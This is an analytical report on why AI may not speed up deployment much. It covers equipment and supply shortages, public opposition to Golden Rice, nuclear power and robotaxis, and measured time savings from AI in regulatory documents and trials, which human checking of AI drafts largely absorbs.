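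The wait for gas turbines has grown from two years just after the pandemic to five or more, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Waits differ between makers. S&P Global reported that Siemens Energy was booked only until fiscal 2028 as of June 2026, though its slots for the next two years were filling quickly.

The three big gas turbine makers have a combined backlog of 220 gigawatts, based on figures in Jaffe (2026), *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*. That is more than three years of output for the whole industry, which can make 60 to 70 gigawatts a year, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. Orders reached 110 gigawatts in late 2025. If customers kept ordering that much annually and capacity stayed the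 same, the queue would grow by seven to ten months each year.

Turbine makers are spending heavily on expansion, but they lack specialised workers and components. A Mitsubishi Power executive told S&P Global that neither demand nor capital was the limit. Renewable Energy Industry points to the blades in the hottest part of the turbine, which few companies have the skill to cast. Foundries cast each blade as a single crystal because the boundaries between crystals in ordinary metal weaken in extreme heat.

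Abecma, a cell therapy for the blood cancer myeloma, is made from the patient's own immune cells, so each patient needs a separate batch. A 2022 survey of American cancer centres, led by Taxiarchis Kourelis of the Mayo Clinic, found a median of 20 patients per centre on waiting lists and a median wait of six months. Capacity has grown since. Legend Biotech, which developed the rival treatment Carvykti with Johnson & Johnson, planned to be able to make 10,000 doses a year by the end of 2025.

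Expanding cell therapy production requires more clean rooms and trained operators, and the FDA must approve important process changes. In January 2024 it approved a change for the cell therapy Yescarta that cut the median time to prepare a patient's treatment from 16 days to 14. Companies can also build more capacity than they need. National Resilience, a contract manufacturer of biological medicines, including cell and gene therapies, decided in 2025 to close six of its ten sites because demand was too low.

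**Laboratory monkeys.** Companies often test antibody drugs on long-tailed macaques, because an antibody designed for a human protein may not bind to the mouse or rat version. China supplied about 60% of American imports of laboratory primates in 2019, but stopped exporting them in early 2020. In 2022 American prosecutors charged Cambodian officials with smuggling wild monkeys labelled as captive-bred, which disrupted supply from Cambodia, the main alternative source.

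Breeders can't replace these animals quickly. A macaque pregnancy lasts about five and a half months and usually produces one infant, which researchers commonly don't use until it is two to four years old. A female born to enlarge the colony can't breed until she is about four. Investors also have to guess how many monkeys companies will need in the 2030s, because the FDA plans to accept alternatives to many animal tests.

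### A design that is ready two years early

Suppose a company needs four years to design a power plant, two more to prepare the site for a large transformer, and another year for installation and testing. AI cuts the design work to two years, but the transformer takes four years to arrive. Whether the faster design saves any time depends on when the company orders the transformer.

| When the company orders the transformer | Finish with four-year design | Finish with two-year design | Time gained |
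|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Year 7 | Year 5 | 2 years |
| After one year | Year 7 | Year 6 | 1 year |
| After two years | Year 7 | Year 7 | None |
| When the design is finished | Year 9 | Year 7 | 2 years |

If the transformer is ordered after two years, it arrives in year 6. That was soon enough for the old schedule, but with the faster design the site is ready in year 4 and stands idle for two years. In the last row, the faster design still saves time because finishing it early means the transformer is ordered earlier too.

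Even that gain could disappear if many companies sped up their designs at once, because they would order sooner and the queue would lengthen. If the lead time grew from four years to six, the transformer in the last row would arrive in year 8 and the plant would be finished in year 9, the same as without AI.

Some buyers already order equipment before they have a customer. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines roughly two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft, according to Global Data Center Hub. Ordering early is risky because the design may change or the project may fall through. AI could reduce that risk by first settling the specifications of the parts with the longest delivery times, even if the rest of the design took as long as it does now.

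### What AI can do about shortages

Published measurements of the time AI saves are scarce, and most come from companies describing their own tools. Centrus lists AI among the things that support its faster schedule but does not say how much time AI saves. GE Aerospace has said that an AI tool for inspecting turbine blades inside aircraft engines roughly halves inspection time. Such a tool frees skilled inspectors for other work, but it would shorten the wait for a new part only if inspection were the bottleneck in production.

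Predicting failures can reduce demand for replacement transformers. The Johns Hopkins researchers suggest using cheap sensors to monitor transformers, and AI could help utilities decide which old ones are safe to keep. If a utility has 1,000 transformers that last 40 years, it needs 25 replacements a year. Making them last 44 years would cut that to about 23, but it wouldn't reduce the number needed for new power plants and data centres.

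AI's most striking results are in finding substitute materials. In January 2024, Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced that they had used AI and conventional simulation to narrow 32 million possible battery materials to 18 in about 80 hours. Within nine months of starting, they had made one of the materials and built a working test battery with it. The material could use up to 70% less lithium than existing ones.

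A company can't put a new material straight into an aircraft or a reactor. AI can predict the average strength of a new alloy, but aircraft rules depend on the strength of the weakest few per cent of samples, which can result from small manufacturing flaws. Engineers therefore have to test samples from real production batches. A substitute that took a week to find and two years to qualify would arrive too late for a shortage that ended in 18 months. AI could save more time by favouring materials that other companies have already qualified for similar uses, or by choosing which tests to run first.

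### Could robots replace the missing workers?

GAO cites a 2025 Energy Department report in which 93% of employers that make nuclear components and fuel assemblies said it was somewhat or very difficult to hire qualified workers. Centrus still expects to add at least 225 people at its centrifuge factory in 2026, up from the 100 it had planned. But companies that hire from the same small pool may just move the shortage to other employers.

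Specialised machines can already save a lot of skilled labour. In February 2024 the British company Sheffield Forgemasters said it had used an electron beam to weld a full-size demonstration vessel for a small reactor in less than 24 hours, a job that normally takes about a year. The machine doesn't depend on general-purpose AI. A manufacturer would still have to qualify the method before using it on a real reactor vessel.

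General-purpose robots have done much simpler work. In November 2025, the robotics company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory, loading over 90,000 metal parts for welding. That is about seven months of full-time work for one person, all on one repetitive task. Robots have probably improved since, but these figures are weak evidence that they could soon cast turbine blades or repair a faulty weld.

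Bayesian Investor forecasts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about the end of the decade. That would still leave a shortage of skilled workers, because they have skills that a typical person lacks. Even if robots had those skills by 2030, that would be too late to help much with turbines due for delivery in 2031. An apprentice electrician who started training in 2026 would qualify at about the same time.

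## How does public opposition delay approved technologies?

A regulator's approval makes a product legal to sell, but voters, courts, city councils, unions and customers can still stop it. The table gives an example of each.

| Route | When it strikes | Example | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and referendums | Any stage, even after decades of use | In 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters rejected a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf | Permanent |
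| Lawsuits | Usually after a permit | Philippine groups sued over Golden Rice in October 2022 | 18 months to a ruling, then a halt of at least 19 months |
| Local permits and cooperation | Between construction and launch | Officials on Long Island, New York, refused to take part in an evacuation plan for the new Shoreham reactor | Permanent |
| Labour campaigns | While politicians write the rules | Massachusetts dropped a robotaxi provision in spring 2026 | At least until the next bill |
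| Refusal to buy or use | After launch | McDonald's and other buyers turned away Monsanto's genetically modified potato, which Monsanto dropped in 2001 | Permanent for that product |

These cases are prominent, so they are weak evidence of the average delay. Many campaigns fail, and a lawsuit may cause no delay if the company can keep working until the court rules. But opposition that succeeds late also wastes the time saved in earlier steps.

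### Golden Rice

Scientists engineered Golden Rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind or kill young children, especially where poor families eat little besides rice. The dates in the table come from a 2024 ruling by the Philippine Court of Appeals, PhilRice (the government institute that developed the Philippine version), and GMWatch's *Bringing GM Golden Rice down to earth*.

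| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2000 | The inventors publish the first version |
| 2001 | Seeds reach the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines |
| By 2008 | Confined field trials under way |
| February 2017 | PhilRice applies for permission for field trials and for use as food |
| May 2019 | Field-trial permit |
| December 2019 | Approval as food |
| July 2021 | Permit for commercial growing, the first in the world |
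| October 2022 | Opponents petition the Supreme Court |
| April 2024 | The Court of Appeals revokes the commercial permit |

Golden Rice took 21 years to get from publication to a commercial permit, and 17 of those years passed before PhilRice applied for the 2017 permits. Opponents probably caused little of that 17-year delay. The first seeds were not suited to farming anywhere, so breeders had to cross them into local varieties. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover found little evidence that activists were to blame, according to WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*. They pointed instead to poor results in the breeders' test plots.

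Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated India's losses from the delay in approving Golden Rice. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* gives their figure as 1,424,000 years of life since 2002. Their model calculates how large the perceived costs of approval must have been to explain the delay, so it assumes the rice was otherwise ready. It almost certainly wasn't ready in 2002, so the figure is better read as the value of having a working Golden Rice than as the harm its opponents did.

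Opposition mattered more once PhilRice had applied for a field-trial permit. Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, sent a protest letter within six weeks. The permit took 27 months. Standard evaluations in the Philippines now take 35 to 40 working days, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) by ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology, although agencies can pause the count while they wait for information.

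The Court of Appeals stopped the crop partly because scientists disagreed about its risks and regulators were not independently monitoring it. The court also found that PhilRice had broken a rule requiring its biosafety committee for each trial site to include an elected local official. One member of the committee in Isabela province held a village office, but had joined the committee as president of a federation of rural clubs. PhilRice added an official in July 2019, two months after it received the field-trial permit. The court decided that this was too late, so the trial permit was invalid, as was the commercial permit that depended on the trial.

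Farmers in some provinces had already begun planting the rice, according to ISAAA's *Philippines Continues Biotech Lead in Southeast Asia* (2022). PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court, but the ban was still in force in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

The Philippines allows other genetically modified crops. Its farmers grow modified corn on 741,000 hectares, and in April 2026 the government approved a modified rice with extra iron and zinc. Even if PhilRice wins its appeal, Golden Rice may not reach the children who need it. Stone surveyed and interviewed more than 115 rice farmers and saw no clear way for the rice to get from their fields to poor families, according to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020).

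### Germany closes its reactors

In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of Germany's 17 nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years. The reactors supplied about 22% of the country's electricity. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami set off the Fukushima accident in Japan. Within four days Merkel had suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors shut down. Later that month the anti-nuclear Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg to lead a German state government for the first time.

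At the end of June, Germany's parliament voted to keep eight reactors closed and shut the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three ran until 15 April 2023 because the country was short of energy after Russia invaded Ukraine.

The reactors had not changed. In May 2011 the government's Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failure. A separate ethics commission still recommended closing them within ten years, because it considered even a very unlikely catastrophe unacceptable when safer sources of energy were available. People who accepted all of the engineers' findings could still disagree about whether the risk was acceptable.

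Public opinion later turned again. In April 2023, 59% of respondents to the ARD-DeutschlandTrend poll said closing Germany's last nuclear reactors was wrong, and 34% said it was right. By then, the owners had spent more than a decade preparing to close them.

### Robotaxis in San Francisco, New York and Boston

In August 2023, Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, both won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, despite the city's objections. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

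California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, citing safety and accusing the company of withholding information about how its car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding for robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024.

Later fights have been more about jobs. New York City gave Waymo a six-month permit in 2025, according to *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* (Khalifeh, 2026). In February 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow robotaxis elsewhere in the state. By June, opposition from the mayor, taxi companies and unions was keeping Waymo's service out of the city, though it operated in ten others, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026).

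Lobbying spending has not resolved the dispute over robotaxis in New York. Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million lobbying New York officials in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). Most of that came from an Uber-backed group that wanted changes to car insurance, so the total is weak evidence about what lobbying for robotaxis can achieve. In September, a Waymo-backed group that includes several well-known New York politicians began campaigning for self-driving cars (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

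Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey's office planned to legalise driverless ride services through an economic development bill, but dropped the provision in spring 2026 after union leaders met the state's economic development secretary (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, based on a Boston Globe report). One of the unions, the App Drivers Union, represents more than 70,000 drivers. Drivers' unions also rallied against Waymo in Cambridge in October (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*).

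Some opponents would let robotaxis operate, but under rules that remove most of the reason for building them. Minneapolis councillors proposed requiring every robotaxi to carry a licensed driver who has access to the controls and is paid at least the minimum wage. Waymo called this a "de facto ban" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring*). The council passed an ordinance on robotaxis, but the mayor vetoed it. On 15 October the council failed to override the veto, and supporters promised to try again (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*).

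So far, public opposition has affected where robotaxis operate more than how many there are. Waymo's fleet still grew from 700 cars in early 2025 to about 4,000 in September 2026. A company facing opposition in Boston can send its cars to Texas, but people in Boston who want a driverless ride have to wait until the politics change.

### Does speed itself lower trust?

COVID-19 vaccines are the best test, because companies developed them in under a year and pollsters asked people about the pace. In September 2020, the Pew Research Center surveyed 10,093 American adults and found that 78% worried more that approval would move too fast, without fully establishing safety and effectiveness, while 20% worried more that it would move too slowly, causing unnecessary delays. Only 51% said they would definitely or probably get vaccinated, down from 72% in May.

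In another Pew survey, of 10,121 adults in February 2021, 69% had received a vaccine dose or planned to get one. By then, the trials had reported results and Americans had received tens of millions of doses. Among those who did not plan to get vaccinated, 67% said a major reason was that companies had developed and tested the vaccines too quickly, and 72% said side effects were a major reason.

These answers don't prove that speed caused the refusals, because people who have already decided against a vaccine may agree with any reason a pollster offers. Better evidence comes from a 2020 experiment in which Sarah Kreps and colleagues asked 1,971 American adults to choose between imaginary vaccines. Emergency authorisation, compared with full approval, made people about 3 percentage points less likely to choose a vaccine. Raising its effectiveness from 50% to 90% made them 16 points more likely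 to choose it.

Emergency authorisation is only a rough stand-in for speed, but the result suggests that people care more about how well a product works than how quickly it is approved. They also care why approval is fast. In a KFF poll of about 1,200 adults in September 2020, 62% worried that political pressure from the Trump administration would make the FDA rush its approval of a COVID-19 vaccine. A fast review by a trusted agency might cause much less concern.

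There is less evidence about medicines developed with AI. In a June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 American adults, 66% said AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines. That doesn't show whether they would take such a medicine, or how they would feel about AI helping the FDA approve one. People might worry more about reviewers relying on AI than about chemists doing so, because the review is supposed to catch the chemists' mistakes.

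### Misinformation or real disagreement?

Developers often blame opposition on misinformation and hope to correct it with better communication. Some opposition is misinformed. In July 2026 a research team at Hunter College in New York reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's taxis and other for-hire vehicles. The team retracted the study after Waymo pointed out serious flaws. The revised version found 62% fewer injury crashes for Waymo (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). But Sam Schwartz, the former city traffic commissioner who led the team, said there were "still problems" and remains a leading sceptic of robotaxis.

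Communication may help people who haven't made up their minds. Researchers at Mapúa University found that Filipinos' acceptance of Golden Rice was associated with communication about it and with how easy they thought it would be to buy, according to ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026). These associations don't show which came first. Across many topics, knowledge seems to matter little. In 2008, Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found a correlation of about 0.08 between people's knowledge of science and their attitudes to it, which would mean that knowledge explains less than 1% of the variation in attitudes.

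Many objections would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. A Massachusetts driver who expects robotaxis to take passengers away isn't misinformed, and better crash statistics won't replace the lost income. MASIPAG argues that poverty and falling real wages cause malnutrition, and that modified crops could leave small farmers in debt and dependent on company-owned seed, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026). The ownership argument is weaker for the iron and zinc rice, because PhilRice developed it with a non-profit institute. The poverty argument is a disagreement about what the government should do first, though a country can raise wages and improve its rice at the same time.

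The second view therefore explains more of these cases. Misinformation matters more in disputes about safety, where correcting it can at least remove a bad argument. Settling disputes about jobs and ownership requires a bargain, such as paying displaced drivers or introducing the technology gradually, and the people who would lose have good reason to hold out for one.

### Can AI shorten this step?

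AI could help most by preventing mistakes that opponents can use to challenge an approval. A program that compared PhilRice's application with the rules could have flagged the missing official in 2017, when adding one would have been easy. It could not have fixed the lack of monitoring, because the government needed inspectors in the fields for that.

Opponents of a project can use AI too. Objector, a British service that attracted attention in 2025, uses AI to find grounds for opposing a neighbour's planning application and helps write the objection, for £45. Officials still have to consider each serious point, so cheaper objections could lengthen a review even if AI also improved the application. AI could summarise thousands of letters for officials, but a court may later ask whether anyone properly considered them.

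AI may also change some people's minds. In an experiment that Thomas Costello and colleagues published in 2024, conversations with a chatbot reduced 2,190 participants' belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average. The effect lasted at least two months. This is encouraging for efforts to correct false claims about vaccines or crops, but less relevant to the drivers in Boston. A company that used chatbots to win over its opponents could also easily lose their trust if they found out.

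Cutting public consultation to save time can delay a project overall. Suppose a developer skips six months of public meetings, and this raises the chance of a lawsuit that stops the project for three years from 10% to 30%. The expected delay from lawsuits then rises from 3.6 months to 10.8, an increase of more than the six months saved. Deploying technology faster can also increase opposition from workers. If robotaxis replace drivers over 20 years, many drivers will retire or change jobs anyway, but if it takes three years, far more of them will have a reason to campaign against it.

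## Which documents and operations can AI speed up?

AI saves a lot of time on the office work of regulated industries, such as writing reports, finding patients for trials and sorting public comments. But saving time on a task brings a product to market sooner only if the task was on the critical path, and most published figures don't show whether it was.

### Reports and applications

After a trial, the company writes a clinical study report describing how it ran the trial and what it found. At Novo Nordisk, these reports run to 500 to 3,000 pages and used to take 6 to 15 weeks, according to Bichard and Mertensmeyer (2025). Novo Nordisk's AI now produces a complete first draft on the day the data become available, and the company has finished 172 reports this way in two years. The two times aren't directly comparable, because a first draft still needs checking and revision.

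Merck (2025) gives a fairer comparison because its figures include human review. After the company introduced AI, the average time to produce a fully reviewed first draft fell from 180 hours to 80, and the calendar time fell from two or three weeks to three or four days. The drafts had half as many errors, though Merck did not say how many remained. The software can write its draft in five minutes, so nearly all of the 80 hours are human work, and a faster AI would save almost no more time.

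The testing firm Resaro examined a Merck tool for writing study reports, according to AI Verify Foundation's *MSD X Resaro* (2025). Resaro treated invented or distorted content as the main risk, but it tested only one report and published no error rate. Getting approval to use the trial data took about two weeks, and so did preparing and running the tests.

The largest reported time saving is in drafting the summaries of laboratory and animal studies for an IND, the application to start human trials. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that software from the company Weave drafted these summaries for two Takeda drugs in 3.7 and 2.6 hours, compared with about 100 hours by hand, which Takeda's writers estimated from experience. A single assessor scored the software's drafts at 70% and 78% of the standard needed for submission.

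The drafts were three to five times as long as an expert's, and 35% of the summaries lacked essential details of the study design. Eser and colleagues reported no critical errors, but they also reported that the drafts always left out a required analysis of the doses prepared for the animals, which met their definition of a critical error. The software used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024, so current AI would probably do better.

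Even if the full 100-hour saving is real, it amounts to about two and a half weeks of one person's work, or less than 5% of the average 380 days between requesting a meeting about an IND and filing the IND.

AI may save more time on trial protocols. Writing one typically takes 6 to 12 months, according to Swissinfo's *AI's next pharma challenge*. The Swiss start-up Risklick says its software can cut the time and cost by up to 35%, which would save two to four months. This is the vendor's best case, though the drug company Debiopharm tested the software and is now introducing it throughout the business. Saving that time would start the trial sooner only if the protocol was holding it up. A company that writes its Phase III protocol while Phase II is still running may have to wait for the Phase II results anyway.

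### Running a trial

Once a trial's protocol is final, staff at each hospital have to extract the visit schedule, entry criteria and rules for reporting side effects. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) tested their company's software with 13 trial coordinators, who finished simulated tasks at least 40% faster when they used it. The software alone was 87.8% accurate, so coordinators still had to check its answers.

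**Choosing sites.** Novartis used AI to choose hospitals for a 14,000-person trial of its cholesterol drug Leqvio. This took a two-hour meeting instead of the typical four to six weeks, according to Aaj News' *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions*. The comparison is Novartis's own, and the two hours probably exclude preparing the data. Hospitals can't start negotiating contracts until the company has chosen them, so choosing them faster often lets the trial start sooner.

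Choosing trial sites well may matter more than choosing them quickly. According to a slide from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2025), 20% of trial sites fail to enrol anyone. If AI identified these sites beforehand, companies could avoid spending months setting them up.

**Matching patients.** The best evidence that AI can shorten a trial comes from a randomised study at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. Researchers assigned 4,476 patients to be screened for a heart-failure trial either by AI, with a quick check by staff, or by staff alone. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* reports that over the same period, screening found 458 eligible patients in the AI group and 284 in the other. Staff then phoned these patients without knowing which method had found them, and 35 from the AI group and 19 from the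 other joined the trial.

The AI judged individual criteria correctly 97.9% to 100% of the time, compared with 91.7% to 100% for staff, according to *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*. The lead researcher said AI could almost halve enrolment time. The ratio of 35 to 19 would cut more than seven months from the 2025 average of 16.3 months. But with so few patients, the true ratio could be anywhere from just above 1 to about 3.

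Only about one in 13 of the eligible patients identified by the AI joined the trial. Once screening is fast, persuading people to take part is likely to become the main limit on recruitment. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* adds that AI could make recruitment harder by designing treatments for narrower groups of patients, because each trial would have fewer people to choose from.

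**Cleaning data.** Before analysing a trial, reviewers look for entries that contradict each other, such as a "mild" side effect that put the patient in hospital. In *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Medical Data Cleaning*, Purri, Patel and Deurell (2025) tested their company's software on ten experienced reviewers, who each spent 30 minutes with a spreadsheet and then 30 with the software. With the software, they worked about three times as fast and their error rate fell from 54.7% to 8.5%, so they handled six times as many entries correctly. Practice may explain some of the gain, since everyone used the spreadsheet first. The patient data were also synthetic.

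Much of this cleaning happens while patients are still being treated, so it delays the results mainly at the end, before the company locks the database against further changes. This final stage takes 36.8 days on average, and Purri and colleagues estimate that the software would save five of them, or 14%. Their headline figure of 33% corresponds to 12 days, the top of their experts' range. Either way, the calendar time saved is much smaller than the sixfold gain suggests, partly because hospitals still have to answer questions about suspicious entries.

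### Environmental reviews, permits and compliance records

Before approving a project likely to have major effects on the environment, such as a large power line, an American federal agency must write an environmental impact statement. A statement usually takes about two to four years, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024), which develops AI tools for this work.

PNNL's *PermitAI* reports that the laboratory's software cut the time spent sorting and summarising public comments by an average of 94% in more than ten real cases. The software sorted comments much as experts did, though PNNL gives no error rate. It also cut the time spent searching earlier reviews by about half. The estimated savings in drafting were smaller. *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) reports that nineteen experts tested AI agents on 102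 tasks drawn from real environmental reviews and judged that the agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. The agents still needed human oversight.

A small percentage saving on a long task can save as much time as a large percentage saving on a short one. Suppose an agency takes three years to complete an environmental impact statement, including six months of drafting and four weeks of sorting comments. Cutting the drafting time by 15% would save about four weeks, or 2.5% of the total, and so would cutting the sorting time by 94%. Neither would help if the agency was waiting for a survey of nesting birds, which can only happen in the breeding season.

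The clearest American example for building permits is in Los Angeles. In April 2025, California announced that the city and county would use AI software from Archistar to check plans for rebuilding after that January's fires. One backer predicted that a process taking weeks or months could take hours or days. The approach is promising because homeowners can correct mistakes before they apply, so fewer plans should be rejected and sent through the queue again. Inspectors still have to visit the finished house.

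Companies also have to check their records against long lists of rules. A controlled study of similar work in court suggests how much time AI might save. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI as an aid for people reviewing requests for a ruling against someone who hasn't answered a lawsuit. With AI, reviewers spent over 25% less time on each legal requirement, and their accuracy rose by 6%. Routine record checks at regulated companies rarely delay a product, unless a licence or an inspection depends on them.

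### A twelve-week report that now takes one

Suppose a company needs twelve weeks after a trial to write the study report, then four weeks to assemble its application. AI cuts the time to write the report to one week. The application also needs stability data, which show how well the drug keeps. The factory normally has to collect these data by storing samples from at least three batches for 12 months and testing them at intervals. The table counts weeks from the end of the trial.

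| Stability data arrive | Filing with a 12-week report | Filing with a 1-week report | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | Week 16 | Week 5 | 11 weeks |
| Week 8 | Week 16 | Week 12 | 4 weeks |
| Week 20 | Week 24 | Week 24 | None |

In the first row, the filing waits for the report, so the company gains all 11 weeks saved on the report. In the last row, the filing waits for the factory, so the faster report increases the slack from eight weeks to 19 but doesn't get the drug to patients any sooner. The company could have gained time by storing the samples earlier, and it has more reason to do so once it knows the report will take only a week.

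Merck describes its study reports as "critical-path" documents, which is plausible for the last trial before an application if everything else is ready. Reports on earlier trials are less likely to delay anything, because a company can often plan the next trial from the main results before the full report is finished. Even saving 11 weeks would cut only about 2% from the 12 years between the start of a drug project and launch.

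Companies have published very little about finish dates. An analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen said in January 2026 that it might take another one to three years before investors could measure how much AI had sped up drug development, according to Aaj News.

### Why checking absorbs the saving

AI can draft a document, but a person or organisation remains legally responsible for it. A doctor signs the study report, a company representative signs the investigational new drug application (IND), and a federal agency has to defend its environmental statement in court. *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published principles in January 2026 that call for more checking when the risk is higher. AI that sorts files therefore needs less checking than AI that produces evidence for an approval.

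People who remain responsible for a document can spend all the time AI saves on checking its draft. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work but reported no significant time saving, because they were still responsible for the patients. The sample is tiny, but the doctors had good reason to keep checking. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues audited three AI products that write up medical consultations and found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of the notes. Many of the failures involved allergies or medicines.

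Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies Amdahl's law to this problem. If a task takes H minutes by hand, and a person using AI spends P minutes giving instructions, L minutes waiting and V minutes checking, then

speedup ≤ H ÷ (P + L + V)

OpenAI said leading models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval test about 100 times faster than experts. When experts reviewed every output and redid the failures, GPT-5, a 2025 model, made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Newer models should fail less often, but if review still took as long, even a perfect model could make the work at most 3.6 times faster.

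A better model needs less checking, but the time falls slowly. In Lijo's model, a checker takes κ minutes on average to find a mistake if there is one, and a missed mistake costs c minutes to put right later. If a fraction q of drafts contain a mistake, and c is large, the best checking time is about

V = κ × ln(q × c ÷ κ)

Suppose κ is five minutes and a missed mistake leads the regulator to reject the application, which loses 1,000 hours. If 30% of drafts contain a mistake, it is worth checking each one for 41 minutes. If a better model reduces that rate a hundredfold, to 0.3%, it is still worth checking each draft for 18 minutes.

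Making mistakes easier to find helps more. If the software linked every figure to its source and κ fell to one minute, checking the less accurate model's drafts would take only ten minutes. AI can also do a first check. Resaro used AI to compare statements with their sources, with people reviewing what it flagged, and found it generally reliable. The formula assumes each draft has at most one important mistake, so the comparison matters more than the exact times.

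With the original κ of five minutes, checking would stop being worthwhile once fewer than about one draft in 12,000 contained a mistake. By the rule of three, showing that the rate was that low would take 36,000 drafts in a row without a mistake. If all 172 of Novo Nordisk's first drafts had been perfect, that would show only that the error rate was probably below 2%. For documents that companies write in small numbers, it will take a long time for a good record to justify dropping the check.

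People may skip checking an AI's work, which makes the AI look faster. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking financial briefs that each contained nine figures. Compared with when it knew the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief when told the rate was a tenth of that. It also missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. A manager who measured only the time spent would have preferred the worse review, though people may behave differently from the AI reviewer.

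AI can add to reviewers' work because it makes long documents easier to write but no quicker to read. Suppose eight people at the company and the regulator each read an expert's 100-page summary at 20 pages an hour, which takes 40 hours in total. If AI made the summary four times as long and nobody cut it, they would spend 160 hours. The extra 120 hours would be more than the roughly 97 hours that Takeda's writers would have saved on the draft.

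### What each saving is worth

The table gives the best available figure for each task. The effects on the finish date are estimates that assume nothing else is late.

| Task | Time saved | Effect on the finish date | What still requires a person or a physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical study report | 180 hours cut to 80 for a reviewed first draft | Up to a few weeks, if the filing waits for it | Expert review and a doctor's signature |
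| IND summaries | About 97 of 100 hours, before editing | Two to three weeks at most | Animal tests and expert editing |
| Trial protocol | Up to 35%, by a vendor's claim | Two to four months at most | Medical judgement and ethics approval |
| Extracting protocol data | At least 40% | Probably very little | Coordinators' checks |
| Choosing trial sites | Most of four to six weeks | Up to six weeks | Contracts and local approvals |
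| Matching patients | 1.8 times as many patients enrolled in the same time | Possibly several months | Consent, treatment and follow-up |
| Cleaning trial data | About two-thirds of the time per entry | About five days | Hospitals' answers and medical judgement |
| Sorting public comments | 94% | Days or weeks | Replies to the objections |
| Drafting environmental statements | Up to 15% | A few weeks | Field surveys and the agency's decision |
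| Checking building plans | Weeks or months cut to hours or days, by a backer's forecast | Weeks, if it avoids a rejection | Official approval and site inspections |
| Checking compliance records | Over 25%, in a study of court filings | Usually none | Human sign-off and inspections |

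## Can simulations and early markers replace slow tests?

A quick test can replace a slow one only after someone has shown that it predicts the slow test's results, which requires having some of those results. Bone scans, simulated patients, liver-cell chips and computer models of wings all have this problem. It is easier to solve when the slow results already exist, because researchers can check the quick test against them.

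### How researchers validate an early marker

A surrogate endpoint is an earlier or easier measurement that a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. A correlation between the two isn't enough, because changing the surrogate may not change the outcome. Grey hair, for example, is correlated with a higher risk of dying soon, but dyeing it doesn't lower that risk. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* therefore ranks the evidence for a surrogate in three levels. The lowest is a plausible biological link, the next is a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome in individual patients, and the highest is randomised trials showing that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome.

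To check whether a marker predicts an outcome, researchers plot each trial as a single point, as *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* explains. One axis shows the drug's effect on the marker and the other its effect on the outcome. They then fit a line and calculate R², the share of the variation in the effect on the outcome that the effect on the marker accounts for. Ten trials with 50,000 patients provide only ten points, so validation takes many trials.

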